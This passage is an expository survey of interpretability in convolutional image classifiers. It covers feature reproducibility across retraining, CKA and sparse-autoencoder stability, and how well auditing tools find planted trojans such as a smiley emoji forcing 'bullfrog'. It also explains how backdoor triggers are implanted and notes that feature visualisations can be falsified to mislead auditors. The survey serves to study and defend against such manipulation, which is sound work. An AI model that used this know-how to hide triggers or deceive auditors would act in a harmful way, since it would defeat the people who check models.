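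However, the theorem applies to the scattering features, not to the classifier that uses them. An adversarial change is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier fail. It usually adds a faint pattern instead of moving pixels, so the theorem on distortions does not cover it. With suitably scaled filters, though, a scattering transform never increases the distance between two images, and this property does cover adversarial changes.

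This limit still allows a hard-to-see change in an image to alter its classification. In a 224×224 grey image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 is hard to see. But the total change, the square root of the summed squares, is 2.24, and the features may change by as much. Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct category 100 points above the next one, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 100. Then a feature change of 1 in the worst direction is enough to erase the lead. An attacker can look for such a change by following the gradient of the scores back through the wavelets to the pixels.

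Not every image necessarily has a harmful change, because the transform may shrink the pattern the attacker needs. If an image's features are more than 2.24 from the classifier's nearest boundary, no change of that size can alter the category. The same guarantee can be calculated for a trained network, but each layer may amplify differences, so the safe distance is usually much harder to establish. Adding learned layers on top of a scattering transform creates the same difficulty.

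### Newer networks

The measurements above date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly concern architectures such as VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. The title of a 2024 paper, *Lost in Translation: Modern Neural Networks Still Struggle With Small Realistic Image Transformations*, suggests that the problem persists in newer networks. However, the older error rates may not apply to networks from 2025 and 2026, whose training data and architectures can be very different.

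The underlying cause remains in designs like ConvNeXt, which downsamples by a total factor of 32. Apart from border effects, its structure therefore guarantees an unchanged output for only one in 1,024 shifts. The effect of the other shifts depends on what the network has learned, and anyone who can run the network can measure it. If a one-pixel shift changes about 6% of predictions, a test on 1,000 photographs would estimate that rate to within roughly 1.5 percentage points.

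## Do the same features return when a network is retrained?

When two networks with the same architecture are trained on the same images from different random starting weights, most first-layer units in one have a close counterpart in the other, but few middle-layer units do. The networks still respond to images in broadly similar ways, so the answer depends on whether we compare individual units or overall responses.

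### Four kinds of sameness

By the strictest definition, the same features return if the retrained network has the same units as the original, in any order. A looser definition requires only that the two networks' units span the same subspace, so that weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's. The networks can also be compared by which images they represent as similar, or by their outputs alone.

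Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, whose values are $a$ and $b$, and the other network has units with values $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. An image with values (3, 1) in the first network has values (2.83, 1.41) in the second. The distances between images are the same in both networks, and a later layer could recover $a$ and $b$ exactly. But no unit in one network exactly matches a unit in the other, because the correlations between them are all 0.71 or −0.71.

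If the second network instead has $a$ and $3b$, each unit matches one in the first network except for scale, and the two networks' units span the same subspace. But the distances between images differ, because $b$ counts for more in the second network.

### Matching units one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks much like AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starts. They ran the validation images through two of them and computed the correlation between every pair of units in the same layer, over all images and positions. They then paired units across the two networks in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared it. The second allowed only one-to-one pairs and maximised the sum of their correlations.

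The best pairs were nearly perfect matches, and for many units both methods chose the same partner. When the methods chose different partners, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for human faces where the other uses five, so one-to-one matching would give the sixth an unrelated partner.

| Layer | Units with no partner above 0.5 | Lowest error when predicting units from the other network |
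|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.16 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.34 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.38 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.42 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient cut-off. The mixed units in the example above would pass, as would an even mix of four uncorrelated units. A conv4 unit without a partner must therefore either combine at least five such units of the other network or respond to something the other network lacks.

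Li and colleagues looked for shared subspaces by training a linear layer to predict each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty on large weights. The strongest penalty gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer, which is presumably the error when all the weights are zero. Relative to that baseline, the best weighted sums reduced the error by about two thirds in conv1 but only an eighth in conv5.

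Li and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them into units differently. The evidence is good in conv1, where about five units were enough to predict each unit fairly well. In conv2, the sparse predictions used only 2.5 units on average, but their error was 0.39, so they missed most of the variation. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why predictions were poor in the deeper layers. One possible reason is that they compared values after the rectifier. If a network replaces $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ with zero whenever $b$ is larger, no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce the result.

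### Comparing the similarities between images

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid matching units altogether. They put one network's values into a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and the other network's values for the same images into $Y$. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute the centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

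$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}},$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the images. The table $K=XX^T$ records how similar each pair of images is in the first network, and the table $L=YY^T$ does the same for the second. The numerator multiplies corresponding entries of the two tables and adds up the products, so the score is high when both networks treat the same images as similar. It ranges from 0 to 1.

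Rotating or reflecting the units does not change these tables, so the networks with $(a,b)$ and $((a+b)/\sqrt2,(a-b)/\sqrt2)$ score exactly 1. The networks with $(a,b)$ and $(a,3b)$ score 0.78.

Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, ignores stretching as well as rotation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure that ignores both can distinguish between layers with at least as many units as there are images. Convolutional networks often have such layers.

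"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compares methods for measuring the similarity between layers, using ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) identified that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and the best version of canonical correlation 15.1%.

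Wider networks were more similar to each other, and early layers needed fewer channels than later ones to reach their highest similarity scores. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, but their later layers differed. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone does not explain the similarity between trained networks.

These results look more favourable than the unit matching partly because CKA gives more weight to directions in which the values vary a lot. Suppose two networks each have 100 uncorrelated directions and share only one. If the shared direction has variance 100 and the others have variance 1, the networks score 0.99, even though about half of each network's variance has no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues, by contrast, rescaled the channels so that all counted equally.

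Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks shared mainly the directions with the largest variance. The last layer before the classifier had 64 units but only about 10 shared dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The aligned weight covariances in Guth and Ménard's study also agreed mainly in their leading directions.

Which features return therefore depends on depth. In the first layer, most individual units return. In the middle layers, the leading directions return, but few individual units do. Near the classifier, most of the shared directions seem to be ones that separate the classes, so they return only if the new network learns the same classes.

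### When the score misleads

CKA can be high for unrelated layers. If two layers of $p$ units contain independent random numbers for $n$ images, their score is about $p/(n+p)$, which is 0.9 for 9,000 units and 1,000 images. The score is high because the diagonal entries of the two similarity tables, which compare each image with itself, are always large.

A convolutional layer can easily have this many values. The first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues outputs 290,400 numbers per image, counting every position. With that many random numbers per image and 10,000 images, the formula gives 0.97. Values in a real layer are strongly correlated, which reduces the problem. The low scores of untrained networks also suggest that the problem doesn't explain the main results on CIFAR-10.

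One correction is to set the diagonals to zero, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) does in a version of CKA that processes images in small batches. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also addresses bias in CKA.

CKA scores also depend on the number of images used. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that most versions of CKA stabilise at about 10,000 ImageNet photographs, but a version that emphasises close neighbours needs 30,000, and its scores depend more on which images are used. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) reports that CKA can also underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional layers and the deconvolutional layers that enlarge an image. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to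 interpret without scores for comparable layers on the same images.

### Units shared by different architectures

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching units in networks with different designs and training. The eight models were three ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and three image generators. One ResNet-50 learned from class labels, one from captions and one without labels.

A generator first produces 1,600 images. The researchers run these through the other networks and resize all the activation maps to a common size. They then correlate every unit of the generator with every unit of each other network, across images and positions. Two units match if each is among the other's five most correlated units. Finally, the researchers keep the generator units that have a match in every other network and merge those that respond to the same thing.

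About 50 shared concepts typically remained, including the colour red, outlines, noses and ears. The matching rule doesn't require a high correlation, so some pairs would pass by chance. If the rankings were random, about 25 pairs would pass for any two networks, whatever their size. But random rankings would hardly ever give a generator unit matches in five networks at once, so chance cannot explain 50 shared concepts.

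The researchers also tested whether the matched units correspond to what is in the picture. They lowered a unit's target values and searched for a new generator input that produced the lower values. In one example, this removed the beer from a glass in the image.

Fifty concepts is still a small number for networks with thousands of units. The paper doesn't report what share of all units has a match, so its results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that many units have none. Some matches may also reflect things that occur together. For example, in one image of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched units in two networks responded where the tongue would normally be.

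The method failed on diffusion models, but *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since shown examples of matching units in diffusion transformers and image classifiers trained with captions.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

An autoencoder's own training also starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features. To measure how well they agree, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, pair up the directions $d_i$ and $d'_i$ in two dictionaries of $k$ features so that the average cosine is as high as possible:

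$$\text{Stability}=\max_\pi\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\cos\big(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. They tested dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2, a vision transformer:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top K autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

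Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half of the features return and the rest are new. The average would also be about 0.5 if every feature returned but pointed 60° away from its earlier direction. Two random dictionaries of this size would score only a little over 0.1, so much does return. They got similar results when they changed 5% or 10% of the data instead of the random start.

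Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, builds its dictionary from real activations. It first groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and stores the centres of the clusters in a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D=WC+\Lambda.$$

The weights in each row of $W$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. The relaxed version adds a small correction $\Lambda$, which lets its rows differ slightly from these averages.

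In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the relaxed archetypal dictionary also contained directions closer to those the classifier uses. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the dictionary direction closest to the classifier's. The average cosine similarity was 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 0.31 with a large Top K one.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) dispute the gain in stability. Two archetypal runs use the same cluster centres, and $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so their dictionaries are identical at the start. If training then changes both in much the same way, they will still agree at the end, but this doesn't show that training would bring two different dictionaries together.

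They repeated the test on a small language model, using random starting dictionaries for both methods. After training, the average distance from a feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run, measured as one minus the cosine, was 0.17 for the Top K autoencoder and 0.35 for the archetypal one. The constraint reduced agreement between runs in this setting. This result may not hold for vision networks, but the objection to the original comparison still applies to them, because the published pseudocode also starts $W$ as the identity matrix.

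Brzozowski and Chung also point out that cosines are misleading when the activations share a large mean. The cluster centres from DINOv2 had an average cosine of 0.30 with one another, which fell to about zero once the mean was subtracted. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. In *Aligned Training* (2026), they tie each feature's detecting weights to its dictionary direction, which improved stability in a language model.

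### The same dictionary can give different features

Two autoencoders with identical dictionaries can still describe the same image differently. In the earlier example, the dictionary has a poodle direction (1, 0), a terrier direction (0, 1) and a car direction (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals poodle at strength 2 plus terrier at strength 1, but it also equals poodle at strength 1 plus car at strength 1.41. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but only the second includes the car direction.

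Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this ambiguity is unavoidable for some dictionaries. For any autoencoder with such a dictionary, another one is equally accurate but activates different features on some inputs. They therefore recommend comparing feature strengths as well as dictionaries. They also show that the strengths are nearly unique if features that occur together point in different enough directions.

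*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output, while individual unstable features had little effect. Together, though, the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear, and each run divided these subspaces into features differently. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about units in 2015. The 2026 study appears to concern language models, so it is only indirect evidence about convolutional networks.

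Another approach is to train one set of features for several networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), all the networks share the same feature strengths, and each network has its own dictionary for turning them back into activations. This removes the need to match features afterwards. But the correspondence is built into the training, so a shared feature isn't evidence that the networks learned it independently. Showing that would require checking how much the feature helps reconstruct each network's activations.

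### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the channels usually keep their order and one can compare each unit directly with the same unit before fine-tuning. Some of the agreement between the two comes from the starting point, as with the archetypal dictionaries. How much remains depends on how far training moves the weights. A penalty can limit this movement, as in the fine-tuned wavelet networks of Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues.

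### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The four networks of Li and colleagues each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation photographs correctly, even though most of the middle-layer units compared had no close match. Networks with similar accuracy can still give different outputs, since two networks that are each right on about 58.7% of the images could both be right on as few as 17% of them. The denoisers trained on separate sets of faces provide stronger evidence of similar outputs, because they generated nearly identical pictures from the same noise.

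Two networks that give identical outputs on every test image can still differ on other images. Suppose unit $a$ responds to wheels and unit $b$ to the road beneath them, and the two always have the same value in the training and test images. One network recognises cars using $a$ and another using $b$. Their outputs agree on every test image, and the two units have a correlation of 1 and a CKA score of 1. But only the first network recognises a car photographed on a ship's deck, where there is no road.

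*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. Several solutions can do equally well on the training data and the usual test, yet behave differently when conditions change. Unit matching and CKA don't solve this problem if they use the same kind of images as the test. Telling the two car detectors apart requires images in which wheels and roads appear separately.

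## Is the structure firm enough to audit a network by?

An auditor tries to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark that happens to appear on many training photographs of one class. The auditor cannot tell from test accuracy, because the test photographs may carry the same watermark. The auditor therefore needs a description of the features of that particular network, not just of convolutional networks in general. The description must cover every cue the network uses, and a second auditor must be able to reproduce it. It must also predict the network's behaviour. If it lists a watermark as a feature, removing the watermark from an image should change the output, and so should adding it to other images.

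Completeness is the hardest requirement for an audit to meet. Suppose a network has learned a cue that appears in one training image in 3,000. An auditor who looks at 1,000 images from the same source has only a 28% chance of seeing the cue at least once. A description that accounts for 99% of the variation in a layer can also miss the cue, because something so rare adds very little to that variation. Repeatability can't be assumed either, since two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can return different features.

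### Planting a trigger on purpose

Nobody has a full list of the cues an ordinary network uses, so when an auditing tool finds none, we can't tell whether it missed any. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting known cues. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for two passes through the data to implant 12 trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger.

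| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers added the pasted pictures and styles to one training image in 3,000. For the natural objects, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object, about one in 1,500 for each trojan. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on a single class. A green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans but was meant to not affect other images. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

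They first tested 16 saliency methods, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a decision. The test favored the methods, because every image already contained a trigger patch and the method only had to highlight it. For comparison they used an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how much the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better on average, and the rest did not.

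Feature synthesis is harder, because it must construct the trigger without any images that contain it. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods, two of them new. Each method produced ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. They were right 49% of the time with the best single method, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of the answers came from people who did. No method helped much with the style triggers. Another group saw the pictures from all nine methods together and did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

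Most of the better methods came from research on attacks. They use an image generator to make a patch that causes the network to classify many different photographs as the target class. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, then searches 265,457 real image patches for those that produce similar activations inside the network. One version of ordinary feature visualisation of the class output also did well, but another did badly.

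Casper and colleagues also visualised the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most strongly raised the target class's score. These pictures helped people less than visualisations of the class output itself. The researchers think the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that many of the ten units had little to do with the trigger.

These scores probably overstate how well the tools would work in a real audit. Each method was given the class the trigger led to and, where relevant, the class it started from. An auditor without that knowledge would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes and look through 10,000 pictures. Planted trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, as the researchers point out, so natural ones may be harder to find. However, the survey participants were not specialists, and a trained auditor might recognise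 more.

### The 2024 competition

The same benchmark became a public competition that ended in March 2024. Entrants had to beat 49% with a new method, again with 100 people and eight options per question, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that an entry by Yun and co-workers set a new record. Across the two rounds, at least some methods let people find every patch and natural-object trigger, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

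The organisers had also planted four secret triggers, all natural objects, which entrants could look for using any method. The triggers were weak. The chair, for instance, produced the wrong answer only 18% of the time.

| Entry | Found | Missed (with the wrong guess) |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and co-workers | Spoon, carrot, chair, potted plant | – |
| Nicolson | Spoon, carrot, chair, potted plant | – |
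| Moore and co-workers | Spoon, chair, potted plant | Carrot (basket) |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon, carrot, chair | Potted plant (Christmas tree) |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Carrot (barrel), chair (white dog), potted plant (boxing gloves) |

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works with words instead of pictures. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns a word such as "carrot" into a vector. A learned linear layer translates this into a direction $v$ among the activations $h$ of the network under test. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the word is then

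$$v\cdot\nabla_h s_c,$$

the rate at which the score $s_c$ rises as the activations move in the direction of "carrot". To find the trojan, Nicolson ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was than an ordinary ImageNet network. A word has to be on the list to be found, so a cue that nobody can name would escape.

Yun's group fine-tuned an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer, and also compared which classes the trojaned network and a clean one confuse. Both entries that found all four triggers thus had the large advantage of a clean network for comparison. An auditor rarely has a copy of the network without the suspected cue, and training a new one on the same images won't provide it if the cue is in the images. Both networks would learn the watermark, so comparing them would not reveal it.

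Casper also set a different kind of test with a known answer, in which entrants had to work out the rule that had produced a convolutional network's training labels. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* describes a confirmed solution, with interventions on the network to check the explanation. It shows that a rule can be fully recovered in a puzzle with one hidden rule, but an ImageNet classifier has a thousand classes and no known answer to check an explanation against.

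### Cues that nobody planted

Researchers call a model that gets the right answer from the wrong cue a "Clever Hans". The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The best-known case of an image classifier relying on an irrelevant cue comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of about 10,000 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses well. The researchers explained each decision with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels. For the neural network, most of the relevance fell on the horse and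 rider. For the Fisher-vector classifier, it fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

Two tests confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened that classifier's decision but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

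The neural network also relied on an irrelevant cue, the padding at the borders of the photographs. The network only accepts square images, so the software had padded the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. People had looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used this cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by having a computer group the maps by similarity, which left them a few groups to examine instead of thousands of maps. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This confirms that the network used the borders, though changing the padding is a less specific test than cutting out a tag.

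Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for such cues. They used principal components of a network's internal features to find candidates, visualised them, and then checked that the cue alone was enough to make the network predict the class. This shows that the cue can fool the network, but because the test doesn't remove the cue from ordinary images, it doesn't show whether the network needs the cue for its correct decisions. They turned the images into a test set, "Spurious ImageNet", for measuring how much other classifiers rely on the same cues. They also offer a correction that reduces this reliance without retraining.

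SNAFUE has also found cues that nobody planted. Pasting a picture of a young child onto a photograph of a tandem bicycle could make a ResNet-18 classify it as a tricycle, presumably because children ride the tricycles in ImageNet. With pedestrian safety in mind, Casper and colleagues also looked for items of clothing that a network might mistake for traffic-related objects. Of 1,000 natural patches, only one worked on at least half of the photographs. They note that the search method may have missed weaknesses, so this result doesn't show that the network is free of them.

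*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a newer approach that aims to search all units at once. A second model that handles both images and text computes a vector for every unit. An auditor can then search for units related to watermarks, for instance, and follow a match to the training images and the predictions. To establish how much the output depends on the watermark, the auditor still has to intervene, for example by erasing it from the photographs. Searching also requires some idea of what to search for, which nobody had in the case of the blue borders.

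### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

An edge detector highlights the bird in a photograph without any training, so a saliency map that highlights the bird may not reflect what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

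Maps based on the plain gradient of the class score changed in both tests, as they should, and so did GradCAM's maps, which use the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the rectifiers, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps barely depend on the network, so they could not help anyone debug it.

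Some methods combine the network's gradients with the image itself. One multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. If four pixels of a handwritten digit have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained network's gradients there are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, the products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.4. With random weights, the gradients might be −0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, which gives 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.2. The signs of the nonzero products have flipped, but a map that shows only absolute values outlines the digit both times. An auditor judging by eye would find either map a sensible explanation.

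*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that whether a method passes the checks depends on the images. It tests methods on pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation in particular, but an auditor still has to test a method on images like those used in the audit.

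*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) assigns relevance to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, so an auditor can also see at what scale the important detail lies. Its maps changed markedly as the weights of a ResNet-18 were randomized. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still assign relevance to the wrong coefficients.

### Do feature visualisations show ordinary behaviour?

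Much of what researchers know about InceptionV1 relies on feature visualisation, so it matters whether the network processes these artificial images as it does photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known class. They ran the visualisation for a class such as "cat" through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of cats. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the level between photographs of the same class and 0 is the level between photographs of different classes.

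The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, because the synthetic images have unnatural colours and textures, but the middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat ought to have those. The check covered only visualisations of the last layer, so it doesn't show that the pictures of curve detectors are equally misleading. There is other evidence for those, including weights that people set by hand.

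Geirhos and colleagues also ask what one can conclude from knowing only the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest values. Suppose the input is a single brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, and two units compute

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,10x-9),\qquad g(x)=\min(1,\,10x).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so their visualisations are the same, but at $x=0.5$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. This problem is provably general. For any rule that predicts a unit's values from its extremes, some unit with those extremes will make the prediction wrong by at least half of the full range, so no rule has a better worst case than always guessing the midpoint. This holds for neural networks as a class, and even for functions that only increase.

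The theorem is about guarantees, and the units of a trained network may be less awkward than $f$ and $g$. An auditor who also has photographs, tuning curves and weights knows more than the extremes. But the theorem is the reason a visualisation can suggest what to test and cannot replace the test, and the researchers recommend using visualisations this way. They also show that someone with access to a network can falsify its visualisations without noticeably changing its behaviour on ordinary images, so a regulator should not rely on visualisations alone.

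### Are newer networks easier to read?

Larger networks have more units, so each unit might represent fewer unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on 767 units from nine networks with about 1,900 participants. For each unit, participants saw nine images that strongly activate it and nine that hardly do, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

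When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither more weights nor more training images improved the scores. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse. Scores were lower for every network tested with feature visualisations instead. The researchers left the vision transformers out of that test because there is no generally accepted way to make visualisations for them.

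Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs produced the most extreme activations in ImageNet. In a harder version for two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues took them from the 99th percentile of activations, which is still extreme. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to guessing when they were visualisations. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version often weren't in the second. This seriously limits an audit, because a cue in an ordinary photograph may not drive any unit to its extreme.

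In most of the networks, units in early layers were no easier to interpret than those in later layers, which seems to contradict Olah's estimate that the Circuits project understood the early layers of InceptionV1 best. But for GoogLeNet, the experiment left out everything before the first inception block, where the lines and edges are. The participants also saw only example images, while the Circuits researchers could read the weights. And the method assumes that each feature belongs to a single unit, so it would miss features that a network spreads over several.

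### Do regular spatial filters help an auditor?

If most spatial filters in a ConvNeXt are close to eight known patterns, an auditor could save a great deal of work by concentrating on the filters that depart from them. The opposing view is that the auditor would then miss most of what is specific to a task, because it lies mainly in the channel weights.

The two views lead to different predictions about a planted trigger. If departures from the eight base patterns are informative, training a network to label images containing a fork as "cicada" should move some of its filters further from those patterns than fine-tuning on clean images would, and forks should activate the channels with those filters. If the spatial filters are uninformative, they should be equally regular in the network with the trigger and the one fine-tuned on clean images, and it should be possible to plant the trigger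 with all the spatial filters frozen.

Each study described so far supplies only part of such a test. Babaiee, Lindeberg and their co-workers measured filters in networks without a planted cue, as did Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues in the networks they kept close to wavelets. The trojan benchmark includes planted cues, but its scores measure what people could identify, not how the filters changed.

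The indirect evidence favours the second view. A ConvNeXt can learn a thousand classes about as well as usual with the eight filters frozen, so learning one more association, between forks and cicadas, should not require new filters. Guth and Ménard found nearly the same spatial patterns in a network trained on random labels, and two networks with identical filters can detect different things if their channel weights differ. The horse classifier that relied on source tags used Fisher vectors, which usually summarise hand-designed descriptors of image patches. Its fixed and fully documented first stage did not stop it from learning the tag. ConvNeXt's units were also harder to interpret than GoogLeNet's, despite its regular filters, but the two networks differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence.

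Also, even a network with no planted cue departs from the eight patterns in ways that matter. Replacing the filters of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with those patterns lowers its accuracy by about six points. If an auditor's rule flagged one filter in a hundred in a clean network, it would raise 66 false alarms among 6,624 filters. Departures would be most useful for finding a cue that the ordinary filters can hardly detect, such as faint stripes at one particular frequency. A fork or a source tag consists of edges and corners, which the network's ordinary filters already detect.

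A known base may work better for comparing properties other than filter shapes. In the competition, the two entries that found every secret trigger compared the suspect network's sensitivities and mistakes with those of a clean network. One could also compare channel covariances after alignment, as Guth and Ménard do for networks trained on different images. But a covariance averages over all the units of a layer. If one unit among 768 detects the trigger and its weights are of typical size, it contributes about 0.13% of the total, which would be hard to distinguish from the differences between two ordinary training runs.

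A direct test would take little compute, because planting the 12 trojans took only two passes through ImageNet. The test would plant them in a ConvNeXt twice, once with the spatial filters frozen and once with them trainable. If the triggers worked equally often both times, inspecting the frozen filters could not reveal the trojans, because those filters would be identical to the clean network's.
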